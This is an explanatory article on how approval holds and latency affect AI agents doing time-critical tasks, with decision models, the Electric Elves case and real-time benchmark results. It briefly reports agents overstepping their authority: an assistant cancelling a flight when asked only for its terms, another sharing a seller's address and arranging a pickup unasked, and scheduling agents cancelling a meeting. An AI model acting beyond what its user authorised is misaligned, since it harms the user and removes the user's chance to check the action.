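# When execution delays defeat time-critical tasks delegated to AI agents

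## What a delay protects and what it can cost

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for a person, such as searching websites, filling in forms, sending messages and paying for things. Many agents stop and wait for the user's permission before an important step. This gives the user a chance to catch a mistake, but in some tasks the delay also means the user misses what they wanted.

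A user asks an agent to book a table for four on Friday at a restaurant that is almost always full. On Tuesday at 18:02, the agent finds that a cancellation has freed a table for Friday at 19:30. The user's settings require approval for every booking, so the agent sends a message and waits. The user is in a meeting and approves the booking at 18:20. The agent submits it, but the restaurant's website rejects it because somebody else booked the table at 18:09.

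The case is an illustration, but products already in use have similar features. Google's Gemini assistant can phone US restaurants to ask for a table. According to GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026), the user first approves a brief, which can include alternatives such as 19:30 if 19:00 is taken. If the restaurant asks for something outside the brief, Gemini ends the call and reports back. It also returns the decision to the user if the restaurant wants a deposit, because it cannot give a card number over the phone. The restaurant may give the table to another caller before the user decides.

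### What a hold is for

TWiT.tv's *What Is an AI Agent?* (2026), a beginner's guide to Meta's agent Muse, explains that an agent works in a loop. It makes a plan, uses a tool such as a web browser, checks the result and repeats this until it has finished or needs a decision from the user. A hold is a deliberate wait between the agent's decision to act and the action itself, during which the user can cancel. Some holds have a fixed length, like the few seconds in which an email program lets the sender take back a message. Waiting for a person's approval is also a hold, but its length is uncertain because nobody knows when the person will next look at their phone.

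A hold might catch mistakes that have several causes. In an earlier edition of its public guidelines for how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) described models that misunderstand a task, are misled by a third party (for example, through malicious instructions in a web page), or understand the task but carry it out wrongly. Users of Instinct, an assistant that takes requests by text message and can use its owner's credit card, have complained of errors that look like misunderstandings or faulty execution. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) reports that one user asked for a flight's cancellation terms and Instinct cancelled the flight. A man in Los Angeles got a $200 cancellation fee for a restaurant booking he had not authorised. Both accounts rest on the users' own posts. If they are accurate, a hold would have suited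 both cases well, because it takes no expertise to reject a message that reads "Cancel your flight?"

Other mistakes are harder to see. A user who receives the message "Book a table, Friday 19:30, four people?" will notice if the day is wrong, but may not notice that the agent has chosen a branch of the restaurant in another town unless the message includes the address. A hold protects the user only if they read the message, have enough information to judge it, and answer.

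Companies tend to put holds in similar places. Meta says Muse always asks before a purchase and, by default, before important actions such as sending an email. AARP, the American organisation for older people, has reported much the same of OpenAI's ChatGPT, and that OpenAI trains it to refuse bank transfers. Amazon's assistant, Alexa+, asks for permission to share profile details with the booking service before it makes a reservation, according to Amazon's *About Dining Reservations with Alexa+*. But companies also regard too much asking as a fault. In the constitution it publishes for its Claude models, Anthropic counts unnecessary check-ins on simple agentic tasks among the habits that make Claude "more annoying and less useful". In the same document, Anthropic asks Claude not to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even on request.

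### Latency and action age

Some delays are also unintentional. The model takes time to compute, pages take time to load, and a booking system may queue requests. These delays are not holds, because they serve no protective purpose. Latency means any time that passes before an action takes effect, whether it comes from the model's computation, the network or a hold.

Action age is narrower. It is the time from the agent's last observation of the situation to the moment its action takes effect:

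action age = time the action takes effect − time of the observation

The term comes from *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents in video games that keep running while the model computes. The paper distinguishes it from response latency, which covers only the time until the model's response arrives. The response may then have to wait for the next step of the game.

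One example comes from Snake, a game in which the player steers a snake around a board. The model chose a left turn, which was safe on the board it observed. But its response took 824 milliseconds, and the game advanced every 667 milliseconds. The snake had moved down before the turn took effect, so the turn led it into a fatal decoy.

The restaurant case works the same way, with different proportions. Suppose the agent needs 20 seconds to write its message to the user and 10 seconds to submit the form after the user says yes. The action age is then 18 minutes and 10 seconds, and the hold accounts for all but 30 seconds of it, so a faster model would hardly help.

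An agent can reduce its action age by reloading the page after the user's approval, so that its last observation is only seconds old. This is worth doing because it prevents the agent from acting on an old price or timetable, but it does not recover a table that someone else booked during the delay. Google's *Booking restaurants in Canada just got easier with AI* (2026) advertises a search for tables available in real time, but even those results start to age as soon as the agent receives them.

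Sometimes a hold adds no latency. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a group of agents that share one person, who is only occasionally available. While a question is pending, the agent can do work that does not depend on the answer, or search existing records for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds one. If the other work takes longer than the person takes to answer, the task finishes no later than it would have without the question. The agent with the restaurant table cannot avoid the delay this way because it has no other work to do.

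### Five ways in which value depends on time

The window is the period in which an action can still achieve its purpose. How much a delay costs depends on when the window closes and on what happens to the value of the action before then. Five patterns cover most of the tasks in which timing matters:

- A race, in which the first valid request takes the prize and later ones get nothing. The agent wants the last table on Friday.
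- A fixed deadline. The agent has to place a bid before an auction closes at 21:00.
- A price that moves. The agent has an order to buy shares, and the price changes while the order waits.
- Damage that accumulates. An online shop is down and loses sales every minute until the agent restarts a server.
- A person's patience. A customer has asked a question in a chat window and will leave if no reply comes.

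The effect of a one-hour hold depends on the task. Before a fixed deadline it may do no harm, provided that the agent asks early enough. An hour's wait at noon still leaves plenty of time to bid, but at 20:59 even two minutes is too long. A race has no fixed deadline because the window closes when a rival acts, and some restaurant tables go within seconds of their release. Rivals may also be programs. Barmann (2026), in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, asks whether people who book by hand can still get the most popular tables.

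Prices fall as well as rise, so a buyer who waits will sometimes pay less. The cost of a hold therefore has to be averaged over many trades, and it is likely to be large when the agent is acting on news that other traders also have. In an outage, losses build up by the minute, so a late repair is still worth making. If the shop loses £200 a minute, a 15-minute hold costs £3,000. The customer in the chat window will give up at some point, but the agent doesn't know when, and the time varies from one customer to the next.

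All of these losses are wait costs, meaning value lost because a correct action comes later than it could have. Only correct actions count, because if the agent had found a table at the wrong restaurant, the user would have lost nothing when someone else took it.

### Cancelling beforehand and undoing afterwards

Recoverability is how fully someone can prevent or undo the effects of a wrong action, and how much money or effort that takes. A hold lets the user cancel an action before it happens, while refunds, free cancellation and delete buttons help undo its effects afterwards. The more fully and easily the user can undo those effects, the less protection a hold adds.

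If the restaurant allows free cancellation, the agent could book the table at 18:02 and then tell the user, who could cancel it at 18:20. The user would make the same decision with the same information as if the agent had waited, and the table would still be available. But if a payment can't be reversed, the user can stop it only before the agent sends it.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) includes a survey question about a very mild version of this choice. An agent can propose adding a 15-minute study session and a reminder to the user's calendar and wait for a reply, or it can add them and then tell the user. The user can edit or delete both entries later, so a delay protects little besides the user's wish to be asked, though some people may care a good deal about that.

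Actions often can't be fully undone. The traveller whose flight Instinct cancelled could perhaps buy another ticket, but only at that day's price and if seats remained. Information is even harder to take back. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes a man who used Muse to sell something on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a price with a buyer, gave out the seller's address and arranged a pickup, but the seller did not realise that anyone was coming. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. A seller can call off such a pickup, but the buyer still has the address. A hold on only the address would not have slowed the negotiation.

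The chance to undo something can also run out. A restaurant may allow free cancellation only until the day before, and a user who reads the confirmation after that will have to pay. Booking first and asking later therefore replaces one deadline with another, although the new one is usually much easier to meet.

TWiT.tv advises users to keep approvals on for anything they cannot undo, such as sent emails and purchases. This generally seems right, but the advice leaves out how quickly the chance to act may pass. Requiring approval for a non-refundable concert ticket can save the user from losing money on a purchase they didn't want, but the ticket may sell out within a minute, before they respond.

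### Costs to the user and costs to others

A restaurant may lose money on a cancellation that is free for the user. Resy, a booking platform, says restaurants have told it that bots and unauthorised resellers often lead to no-shows and late cancellations, which hurt their business. Resy's complaint is about resale, but an agent that books three tables to be safe and drops two at the last minute would leave the restaurants with the same empty seats. British restaurants already report difficulty handling automated booking requests, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026).

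Reservations in online shops can cause a related problem. The RealReal, which sells second-hand luxury goods, reserves an item for 20 minutes once a shopper puts it in a cart. Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026) describes a test in which Mia Sato, a journalist at The Verge, told Muse to put ten items in the cart and add them again whenever the reservations expired. Other shoppers could not buy the items for much of the day, apart from short gaps, and Sato bought none of them. Muse was following instructions, and the test does not prove that any shopper lost a purchase. Meta requires Muse to ask before it buys, but this rule did not help the other shoppers because Muse never bought anything.

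In ordinary use, a cart reservation of this kind solves the restaurant problem well. The item stays available for 20 minutes while the user decides, so the user loses nothing from a hold of that length. But other shoppers have to wait to find out whether they can buy it.

Holds can also harm other people more directly. When an agent waits for permission to restart a shop's server, the shop's customers wait too, though nobody asked them about the extra check. They would also suffer if the agent acted immediately and made the wrong repair.

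### The question and the evidence that bears on it

Whether a delay does more harm than good depends on how often the agent is wrong, how often a person would notice in time to cancel, how much of the damage someone could undo later, and how much the delay reduces the value of correct actions. A break-even rule can combine these quantities into one comparison, but they have to be estimated first. Another question is whether the agent can act quickly while still leaving a person the chance to cancel.

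Timed tests provide the cleanest evidence because they allow a direct comparison. Pan and colleagues can run the same game with the clock paused and with it running. However, their agents play Tetris and Mario rather than doing everyday tasks such as booking tables. Records from financial markets and auctions cover real money and delays, but much of this evidence concerns human traders and bidders or conventional trading software, so it applies to AI agents only by analogy. Incident records provide similar evidence for outages, and experiments on waiting show when customers give up.

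Reports from users of agents are closest to the subject but the least representative, because people tend to post about an agent when something has gone wrong, and a user who loses a table during a hold may never find out why. Research on confirmations has a different limitation. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and Gupta, 2025) had 48 people monitor agents and repair their mistakes, to work out where in a long task the agent should stop and ask. The study aimed to save time on the task, not to get a table before someone else does. The settings of agent products are evidence of what companies think their users will accept, but they may reflect legal caution or competition as much as any measurement of the harm a delay does.

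## Theories of when to wait and when to act

A hold is worth having if, on average, it prevents more loss than it causes. Computer scientists and economists have studied versions of this problem for decades, but a simple rule with invented numbers is enough to show how the two losses compare.

### A break-even rule

Suppose an agent has decided to act but first waits for a time t, and the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. Let

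- q be the chance that the action is wrong,
- c(t) be the chance that the user catches the error within the hold,
- L be the loss left after any later refund or reversal,
- V(t) be the value of a correct action at time t.

The hold pays when

q · c(t) · L > (1 − q) · (V(0) − V(t))

The left side is the average loss that the hold prevents, and the right side is the average wait cost, which includes the factor 1 − q because only correct actions have a wait cost. The rule is only an illustration. It assumes that every error causes the same loss and ignores the nuisance of answering messages.

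Suppose an agent is booking a restaurant table worth $100 to the user. The agent gets the booking wrong 5% of the time, the user would notice half of these errors during the hold, and each uncaught error costs $50 in cancellation fees. There is a 90% chance that somebody else takes the table during the hold, so the expected value of a correct booking falls from $100 to $10. The hold gains 0.05 × 0.5 × $50 = $1.25 and costs 0.95 × $90 = $85.50. Even if the user caught every error, the gain would be only $2.50.

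An agent is about to make a $20,000 payment that nobody can reverse. The agent is wrong 2% of the time, the user would again catch half of the errors, and the delay costs $5. On average, holding the payment gains 0.02 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $200 and costs 0.98 × $5 = $4.90.

Solving the rule for q gives the error rate at which a hold breaks even, which is 78% for the table and about 0.05% for the payment. The answers for these two tasks would therefore stay the same even if the guesses about q were far off. Many tasks fall between these two, and for them a wrong guess could change the answer.

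The rule changes a little if the agent can act only with the user's approval. If the user doesn't answer, correct actions are blocked as well as wrong ones. That may be acceptable for the payment, which the user can approve the next day, but the user won't get the table unless they answer in time.

### Holds that are too short

Value can disappear faster than people read their messages. Suppose an agent is about to buy a non-refundable airline ticket for $500. It picks the wrong flight 10% of the time, and the user then loses the whole $500. The airline adds a free checked bag, worth $20 to the user, if the agent buys within 30 seconds. After that, waiting costs nothing more. With some assumed chances of catching an error, the rule gives these results:

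| Length of hold | Chance of catching an error | Gain | Wait cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 minute | 5% | $2.50 | $18 | −$15.50 |
| 10 minutes | 30% | $15 | $18 | −$3 |
| 1 hour | 60% | $30 | $18 | +$12 |

The one-minute hold is the worst choice, because it loses the bag and almost never catches a mistake. The user would do better with no hold or a much longer one, though a designer might choose one minute as a compromise between speed and safety.

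Races often have a similar problem. Suppose a table that is still available has a 50% chance of being taken in any five minutes. If it is worth $100 at the start, the first five minutes of waiting cost $50 on average, the next five $25, and the next five $12.50. Waiting is most expensive at the beginning, when the user has probably not seen the message yet.

Other tasks lose value differently. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes "urgency", where the loss grows with every bit of delay, from "deadline", where delay does little or no harm up to some point and then a lot. The shop's outage is a case of urgency, and the auction has a deadline. The paper also lists uncertain deadlines, which apply to both the race for a table and the customer in the chat window.

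### Asking for a limited time

An agent can also ask the user and then act by itself if no answer comes. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, worked out when this is better than acting at once or waiting indefinitely. Such a plan, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy, sets out in advance who may decide, for how long, and what happens next. In their notation, H(5)A means the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides.

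The model has four parts. Decision quality is the average value of the decision a person or agent would make, taking possible mistakes into account. Response probability is how likely the person is to reply at each moment. The wait cost grows until a deadline and then stays at its maximum. The agent may also be able to gain time through an action that has its own downside, such as postponing a meeting.

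Without that last option, the expected utility of asking the user until time T and then acting is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) · [U(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) · [A(T) − W(T)]

Here p(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, U(t) is the quality of the user's decision, and W(t) is the wait cost up to t. S(T) is the probability that the user has not replied by T, and A(T) is the quality of the agent's own decision at T. The integral covers replies that arrive by T, weighting the value of each reply, minus the wait cost up to then, by how likely it is. The last term covers the case in which the agent has to decide alone at T, with the wait cost for the whole period subtracted.

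The model subtracts the wait cost whether or not the decision is right. This makes sense for meetings, which Scerri and colleagues had in mind, because the people waiting lose time either way. It fits the restaurant example less well, because waiting there has a cost only if the booking is correct.

Differentiating the formula with respect to T shows how long to wait. If the quality of both decisions stays constant, another moment of waiting is worthwhile as long as

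r(t) · (U − A) > W′(t)

where r(t) is the rate at which a user who has been silent so far replies, and W′(t) is the rate at which the wait cost is rising. Suppose the user's decision is worth 100, the agent's is worth 60, and the user takes five minutes to reply on average, with the same chance of replying at every moment. Waiting then gains 40 ÷ 5 = 8 per minute. If the wait cost rises by 10 a minute, the agent should not ask at all. If it starts near zero and its rate goes up by 1 every minute, the agent should ask, wait eight minutes and then act.

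If the cost rises by a steady 5 a minute, the agent should ask the user and never take the decision back, even though the total cost could become very large. After an hour of silence, the agent faces the same choice as at the start, because the next minute still costs 5 and gains 8. Scerri and colleagues reach the same conclusion for any case in which the wait cost does not accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant. The agent should take the decision back when, at some point, the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the advantage of the user's decision over its own. This is more likely if costs accelerate, the agent decides nearly as well as the user, or the user is unlikely to reply.

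The assumption of a constant reply rate matters a great deal here. When an engineer hasn't answered a message about a broken server for half an hour, the most likely explanation may be that they are asleep. Their silence is then evidence that they won't reply in the next minute either, so a time-out can make sense even though the shop loses the same amount every minute.

Scerri and colleagues also generated random problems with between 3 and 25 possible decision-makers. One was an agent that could answer instantly but made the worst decisions. When the harm from waiting grew very slowly, the best strategy was usually to give the decision to the best decision-maker and leave it there. When the harm grew quickly, the best strategy was usually to give the best decision-maker a short time to answer and then let the agent act. Between these extremes, the best strategies varied more, and some included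 several attempts to gain more time.

### Actions that buy time

An agent that pays to extend the window may not have to choose between a good decision and a timely one. If it buys D minutes at time s, the wait cost at a later time t becomes

W(s) + [W(t − D) − W(s − D)]

plus the price of the change. The cost up to s stays as it was, but from then on the cost grows only as fast as it did D minutes earlier. Postponing a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is about to start, for instance, means that the next few minutes cost as little as the same minutes did a quarter of an hour before the original start.

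Postponing a task to give the user more time to reply helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, because users who nearly always reply quickly don't need the extra time and users who hardly ever reply won't use it. No single number of postponements is best in general. A second postponement may add little once the first has slowed the rate at which the harm from waiting grows, and it usually annoys people more.

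The 20-minute cart reservation at The RealReal is an action of this kind, and it is free for the shopper. An agent could also ask a restaurant to hold a table for ten minutes while it contacts the user. The restaurant may refuse, or it may lose another guest in the meantime, a loss that the agent's calculation may not include.

### The Electric Elves

Scerri and colleagues developed the model after an earlier approach had failed in their own office. Their system, Electric Elves, gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California an agent called Friday. Friday tracked its user's location, rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and helped choose speakers for research meetings. It also had to judge whether its user would arrive at a meeting on time. If the user was late and Friday had not told the other attendees, they waited in the room.

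In the first version, Friday learned from examples which decisions to make and which to leave to its user. When it had learned to leave a decision to the user, it waited indefinitely. Colleagues turned up for meetings and wasted their time because no answer came. The researchers then added a time-out so that Friday acted on its own if the user didn't reply within five minutes. This helped, but one Friday agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time-out forced it to decide. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give.

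The model explains why the same five-minute time-out could work well in one place and badly in another. Users took about five minutes on average to answer a message on their office computer, but about an hour on a handheld device. If the chance of a reply is constant over time, 63% of users in the office would answer before the time-out, compared with 8% of those using a handheld. The agent would therefore nearly always make the decision for handheld users. That does little harm if it decides as well as the user, but Scerri and colleagues estimated that for some meetings the user's decision was about ten times as valuable as the agent's.

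Friday also postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. Every postponement followed a rule the agent had learned correctly, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else. One long postponement would have been much better, but the agent would have had to plan further ahead to find it.

The researchers replaced this version with a Markov decision process, a method that calculates the best action in each situation from what might happen next and how likely it is. The new version penalized rescheduling and effectively banned a fourth postponement of the same meeting. Users could also add their own rules, such as forbidding rescheduling into the lunch hour.

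Scerri and colleagues used their simpler model to compare four strategies for different meetings. The user was an active participant in the small meeting and a passive one in the large meeting. Higher numbers are better:

| Meeting and location of the user | Act at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
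| Small meeting, away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, in the office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

These calculations use rough estimates. The enormous losses in the third column come from assuming that losses from waiting grow exponentially, so the exact figures mean little and the ranking is more informative. Asking the user and waiting a limited time for a reply does well in three of the four cases. In the last case it is no better than acting at once, because a user who is away would probably reply too late for a large meeting.

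Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated the old version's serious mistakes. This is encouraging, but the users worked in the group that built the system, and the researchers did not run the two versions side by side. Some users also started coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

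In *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004) later applied the same idea to large numbers of drones supervised by a few people. They planned the transfers of control in advance so that people could make important decisions without slow replies disrupting the whole group.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

An agent that isn't sure what its user wants can also leave the matter alone. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, included this option in a model for LookOut, a program that read a user's emails and offered to put meetings in their calendar. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz starts from the probability p that the user wants the service. The expected utility of acting is

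p · u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(act, not wanted)

and there are similar formulas for asking and for doing nothing. On a graph with p along the bottom, each option is a straight line, and the best option is whichever line is highest. Doing nothing is usually best when p is low and acting is best when it is high. Asking is best in between, because an unwanted question does less harm than an unwanted action. Two thresholds therefore separate the three options.

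If a user is in a hurry, failing to provide a service they want does more harm, so the program should need a lower probability that they want it before acting. Interruptions also do harm. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) models this harm as depending on what the user is paying attention to and how the message appears. A notification that the user has to dismiss is more disruptive than one that disappears by itself.

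In some tasks, a hold is never the best choice, whatever the agent's error rate. In the restaurant example, where q is the probability that the agent is wrong, acting at once is worth $100 − $150q on average, and a hold followed by the booking is worth $10 − $35q. Acting at once beats doing nothing if the agent is wrong less than 67% of the time. The hold beats doing nothing only if the agent is wrong less than 29% of the time, and at those error rates acting at once is better still. Users who want a say in such bookings have to set the agent's authority in advance. For the $20,000 payment, by contrast, the hold is better than paying at once unless the agent is right more than 99.95% of the time.

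LookOut's time-outs worked in the opposite way to Friday's. If the user ignored its question, the program made an apologetic gesture and disappeared without doing anything. It waited longer when it calculated a higher probability that the user wanted help. Doing nothing was a sensible default for a calendar entry the user could easily make later, but would be a poor one for an agent watching a server fail. Scerri and colleagues point out that Horvitz's model does not allow for a user who fails to answer in time. Their own model gives the same choices as his when waiting does no harm, but the choices can differ when waiting does significant harm.

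The agent may also use the time to think. *On Risk and Time Pressure* (2021) models a choice between thinking, which takes several steps to produce a solution, and doing, which is risky but may succeed at once. Thinking is the safe option when time is unlimited, but when little time remains, the agent is unlikely to finish thinking and the gamble becomes the better choice. The same reasoning can apply to waiting for a user's approval. If approval will probably come too late, the agent may do better to rely on its own judgement, even if that judgement is worse than the user's.

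### The option value of waiting

Economists have studied this problem for actions that nobody can undo. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered whether to develop a natural area when people do not yet know how valuable it will be. People who preserve the area can still develop it later, but they can't restore it once they have developed it. Preservation therefore has an extra value, because it lets people use what they learn in the meantime. The OECD defines this quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying a decision when the outcome is uncertain and delay gives a chance to learn.

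Robert Pindyck gives a numerical example in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990). A firm can build a factory for $800 that will make one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 now, but next year the price will rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory's output is worth $1,100 on average, so building now gives an expected profit of $300. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up, the expected profit is $386 in today's money, so the chance to wait is worth $86.

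This figure combines a gain from learning with a loss from delay, which the definitions in Traeger's (2013) *What's the Option?* can separate. If the firm waited a year but learned nothing, its expected profit would be worth only $272.73 today, so delay alone costs $27.27. Learning the price raises the value of waiting to $386.36, a gain of $113.64. Subtracting the cost of delay from this gain leaves $86.36, which Pindyck rounds to $86. This is the same comparison as in the break-even rule, with the gain from learning in place of the errors a user would catch.

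Traeger calls the $113.64 the quasi-option value and the $86.36 the Dixit–Pindyck option value, after the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. The two can give different impressions of the same choice. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the firm's best result when it can wait minus its best result when it must decide now or never. It is zero when waiting isn't worth its cost, even if the firm would learn something useful. In the restaurant example, the user's check would prevent $1.25 of losses on average, but the option to wait is worth nothing because waiting costs far more than that.

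*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) found that, under plausible assumptions, a firm can do best by waiting until a project's benefits are twice its cost. But waiting is worth less when the firm has less to lose. If Pindyck's factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because it would lose more from a year without sales than it would gain from the chance to avoid a bad investment.

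The option to wait also has no value if the opportunity exists only now, if the decision-maker will learn nothing by waiting, or if they can reverse the action later without loss. Pindyck notes that irreversibility matters less when there is less time to delay. A permanent action therefore does not always call for a pause. With the non-refundable concert ticket, the user has almost no chance to learn anything before tickets sell out. If the risk of a mistake is too high, the alternative is not to buy one at all.

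Competition can also remove the option to wait. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) describes two equally placed firms competing for an opportunity that goes entirely to the first to act. Each wants to act just before the other, so one of them acts as soon as there is any profit to make. Waiting then has no option value, and the ordinary rule applies that a firm should act if the expected benefits exceed the costs. Grenadier (2002) also finds that competition sharply reduces the value of waiting.

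Rivals can also slow each other down. In Weeds' main model, two firms can start research towards the same patent, but neither knows when it will make the discovery. If one starts, the other may start immediately, and both then pay for an expensive contest. Because they foresee this, both may wait longer than a single firm would. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay together until someone begins the final sprint. An agent booking a restaurant table has no such reason to wait, because the first valid booking ends the contest.

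A hold differs from these investments because waiting may not bring new information. A firm that waits a year will learn next year's price whether or not anyone pays attention, but an agent that waits for a sleeping user loses time without learning anything.

### Numbers the models need

The numbers that go into each of these models have to come from elsewhere. Estimating q requires knowing how often the agent is wrong on that kind of task. LookOut used a program trained on about 1,000 emails to estimate the probability that a user wanted help, but the values of the possible outcomes were defaults that users could change. An agent that books restaurants, moves money and repairs servers would need separate estimates for each task, because its errors and their consequences differ between tasks.

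The chance of catching an error, c(t), is harder to estimate than the time people take to reply. Scerri and colleagues had estimates of reply times but assumed that every reply was correct, whereas a user might quickly approve a message about the wrong restaurant. They also warn that users are less likely to answer any one decision promptly when given many at once, so a value of c that holds for one message a week may be much too high for twenty a day.

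Some professions can estimate V(t). In *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (1991), Horvitz and Rutledge asked how much a patient's risk of death would increase if emergency treatment started later, and expressed the result in micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of dying). Doctors can draw on experience with earlier patients, and traders have formulas for the cost of a slow order. A person who wants a restaurant table on Friday usually has neither past cases nor a formula to go by, and the restaurant's website will not show how many other people are trying to book the same table.

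## Tests of agents while the clock runs

Researchers can measure the harm from one kind of delay by giving an agent the same task twice, once with the task continuing while the model computes its next step and once with the task paused until the model answers. An agent that fails both times probably lacks the skill, while one that succeeds only when the task pauses was too slow. Some tests also slow the task down to measure how much more time the agent would have needed.

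Most benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, pause the task while the agent decides what to do. An agent's score is therefore a poor guide to whether it could book a popular restaurant table before someone else does.

### The first tests, in 2025

Meta's Gaia2 is the timed benchmark closest to everyday errands. *ARE* (2025) introduced it, and *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports how a range of models did on it. The agents work in a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service, and time passes while they compute. In one task, the agent must ask the colleagues its user is meeting that day who will order the cab. If nobody has replied after three minutes, the agent must order it. Electric Elves used the same kind of time-out.

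Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they work through a problem before they act. With more effort, OpenAI's GPT-5 did better on tasks with many steps and worse on tasks with strict timing:

| Reasoning effort | Many-step tasks passed | Timed tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

Froger and colleagues then ran the timed tasks again without counting the time the models took to generate text. GPT-5 with high effort now passed 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 had therefore failed every timed task it could otherwise do because it was too slow. It still failed the other two-thirds, perhaps partly because some tasks needed several actions at almost the same moment and the test software let the agent take only one at a time.

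Using a smaller model saves time but can make decisions worse. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, studied this trade-off in simulated share trading. They shortened each model's response time by storing parts of the model less precisely, which also makes its answers worse. Their largest model, with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), gave these results:

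| Average response time | Result of one day's trading |
|---|---|
| 1,302 milliseconds | +17.2% |
| 801 milliseconds | +23.1% |
| 713 milliseconds | +26.5% |
| 623 milliseconds | +12.9% |
| 558 milliseconds or less | 0% |

Faster responses earned more until the damage to the model outweighed the gain in speed. A model half the size answered in 386 to 619 milliseconds and lost money at every setting. Kang and colleagues argue that speeding up a poor trader can increase its losses, but their figures are uneven. Two versions of the smaller model lost 7.3% and 12.9%, though their response times differed by only 8 milliseconds.

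The test also covered only two stocks on one day, and a rule in the simulator set how much worse the slower agents' prices were. It is therefore better evidence about the trade-off between speed and quality than about how much a second's delay costs in a real market.

The same researchers had models play the fighting game Street Fighter, in which a character's move takes about 200 milliseconds, so answering faster than that gives no advantage. A model that answered in 195 milliseconds did best, and a smaller one that took 142 milliseconds did much worse. For the same reason, a hold that ends before tickets go on sale does no harm.

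*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares agents that plan at length with agents that react quickly. Its Real-Time Reasoning Gym has three games: crossing a busy road, playing Snake and cooking with a partner. The gym measures time in tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces one after another. When the time between game steps dropped from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the planning agent's average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 out of 1. Time pressure did not affect the quick agent, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

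Wen and colleagues also ran two models side by side. One planned without interruption, and the other read the unfinished plan and chose a move before each deadline. The score of this combination, AgileThinker, fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 under the same increase in time pressure. It also scored highest when the researchers measured time by the clock instead of in tokens. In that test, the games advanced once every six minutes, but the planning agent still scored between 0 and 0.12 because its model took so long to finish a plan.

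### The gap in late 2026

The gap remained in tests from October 2026 that used much stronger models. For *GYM-ANYTHING-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built 100 small video games in which timing matters. In one, the agent has to enter a code on an on-screen keyboard whose keys keep moving, so a key may have moved by the time the click arrives. The agent sees only screenshots and acts only through a mouse and keyboard.

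AI coding agents wrote the games. For each game they also wrote a solution that uses the program's hidden data, to prove that a player can win. Other agents then checked each game for faults and for shortcuts that would let a player avoid acting in real time. Each game has a second version with the same goal and controls that doesn't require quick reactions.

At a very high reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 17% when they ran four times slower, 48% at 16 times slower, 57% at 64 times slower and 75% when they paused for each response. Aggarwal and Welleck note that such agents often need more than ten seconds to choose one action. At 16 times slower, about 0.6 seconds of the game pass during ten seconds of computing. Even at 64 times slower, Astra scored 18 percentage points below its paused score, so some games were hard for it unless they paused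 while it computed.

Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to very high increased its pass rate from 58% to 75% on games that paused while it reasoned, but only from 8% to 9% at normal speed.

The twins help explain other models' failures. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5% of the timed games and 57% of their twins, so it mostly had the skill to pass but was too slow. The open model Qwen3.8-27B passed 1% of the timed games and 2% of the twins, so a faster version would probably fail too.

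One of the researchers tried 20 of the games, seeing each for the first time, and solved nine in an average of 2.2 minutes per game. This is a small sample from one person, but it suggests that the games are not impossibly fast. The builders designed the games so that slow players would fail, so the 9% score does not estimate how often agents are late in ordinary work.

Pan and colleagues found that the ranking of two models can reverse when games keep running while the models respond. Their RealtimeBench has 180 tasks in six types of game and scores progress from 0 to 100. GPT-6.1-sol, which writes out its reasoning, took about 19 seconds per response. Jev, a "decision model" that only picks from a list of permitted actions, took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types when the games paused for each response. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged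 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51.
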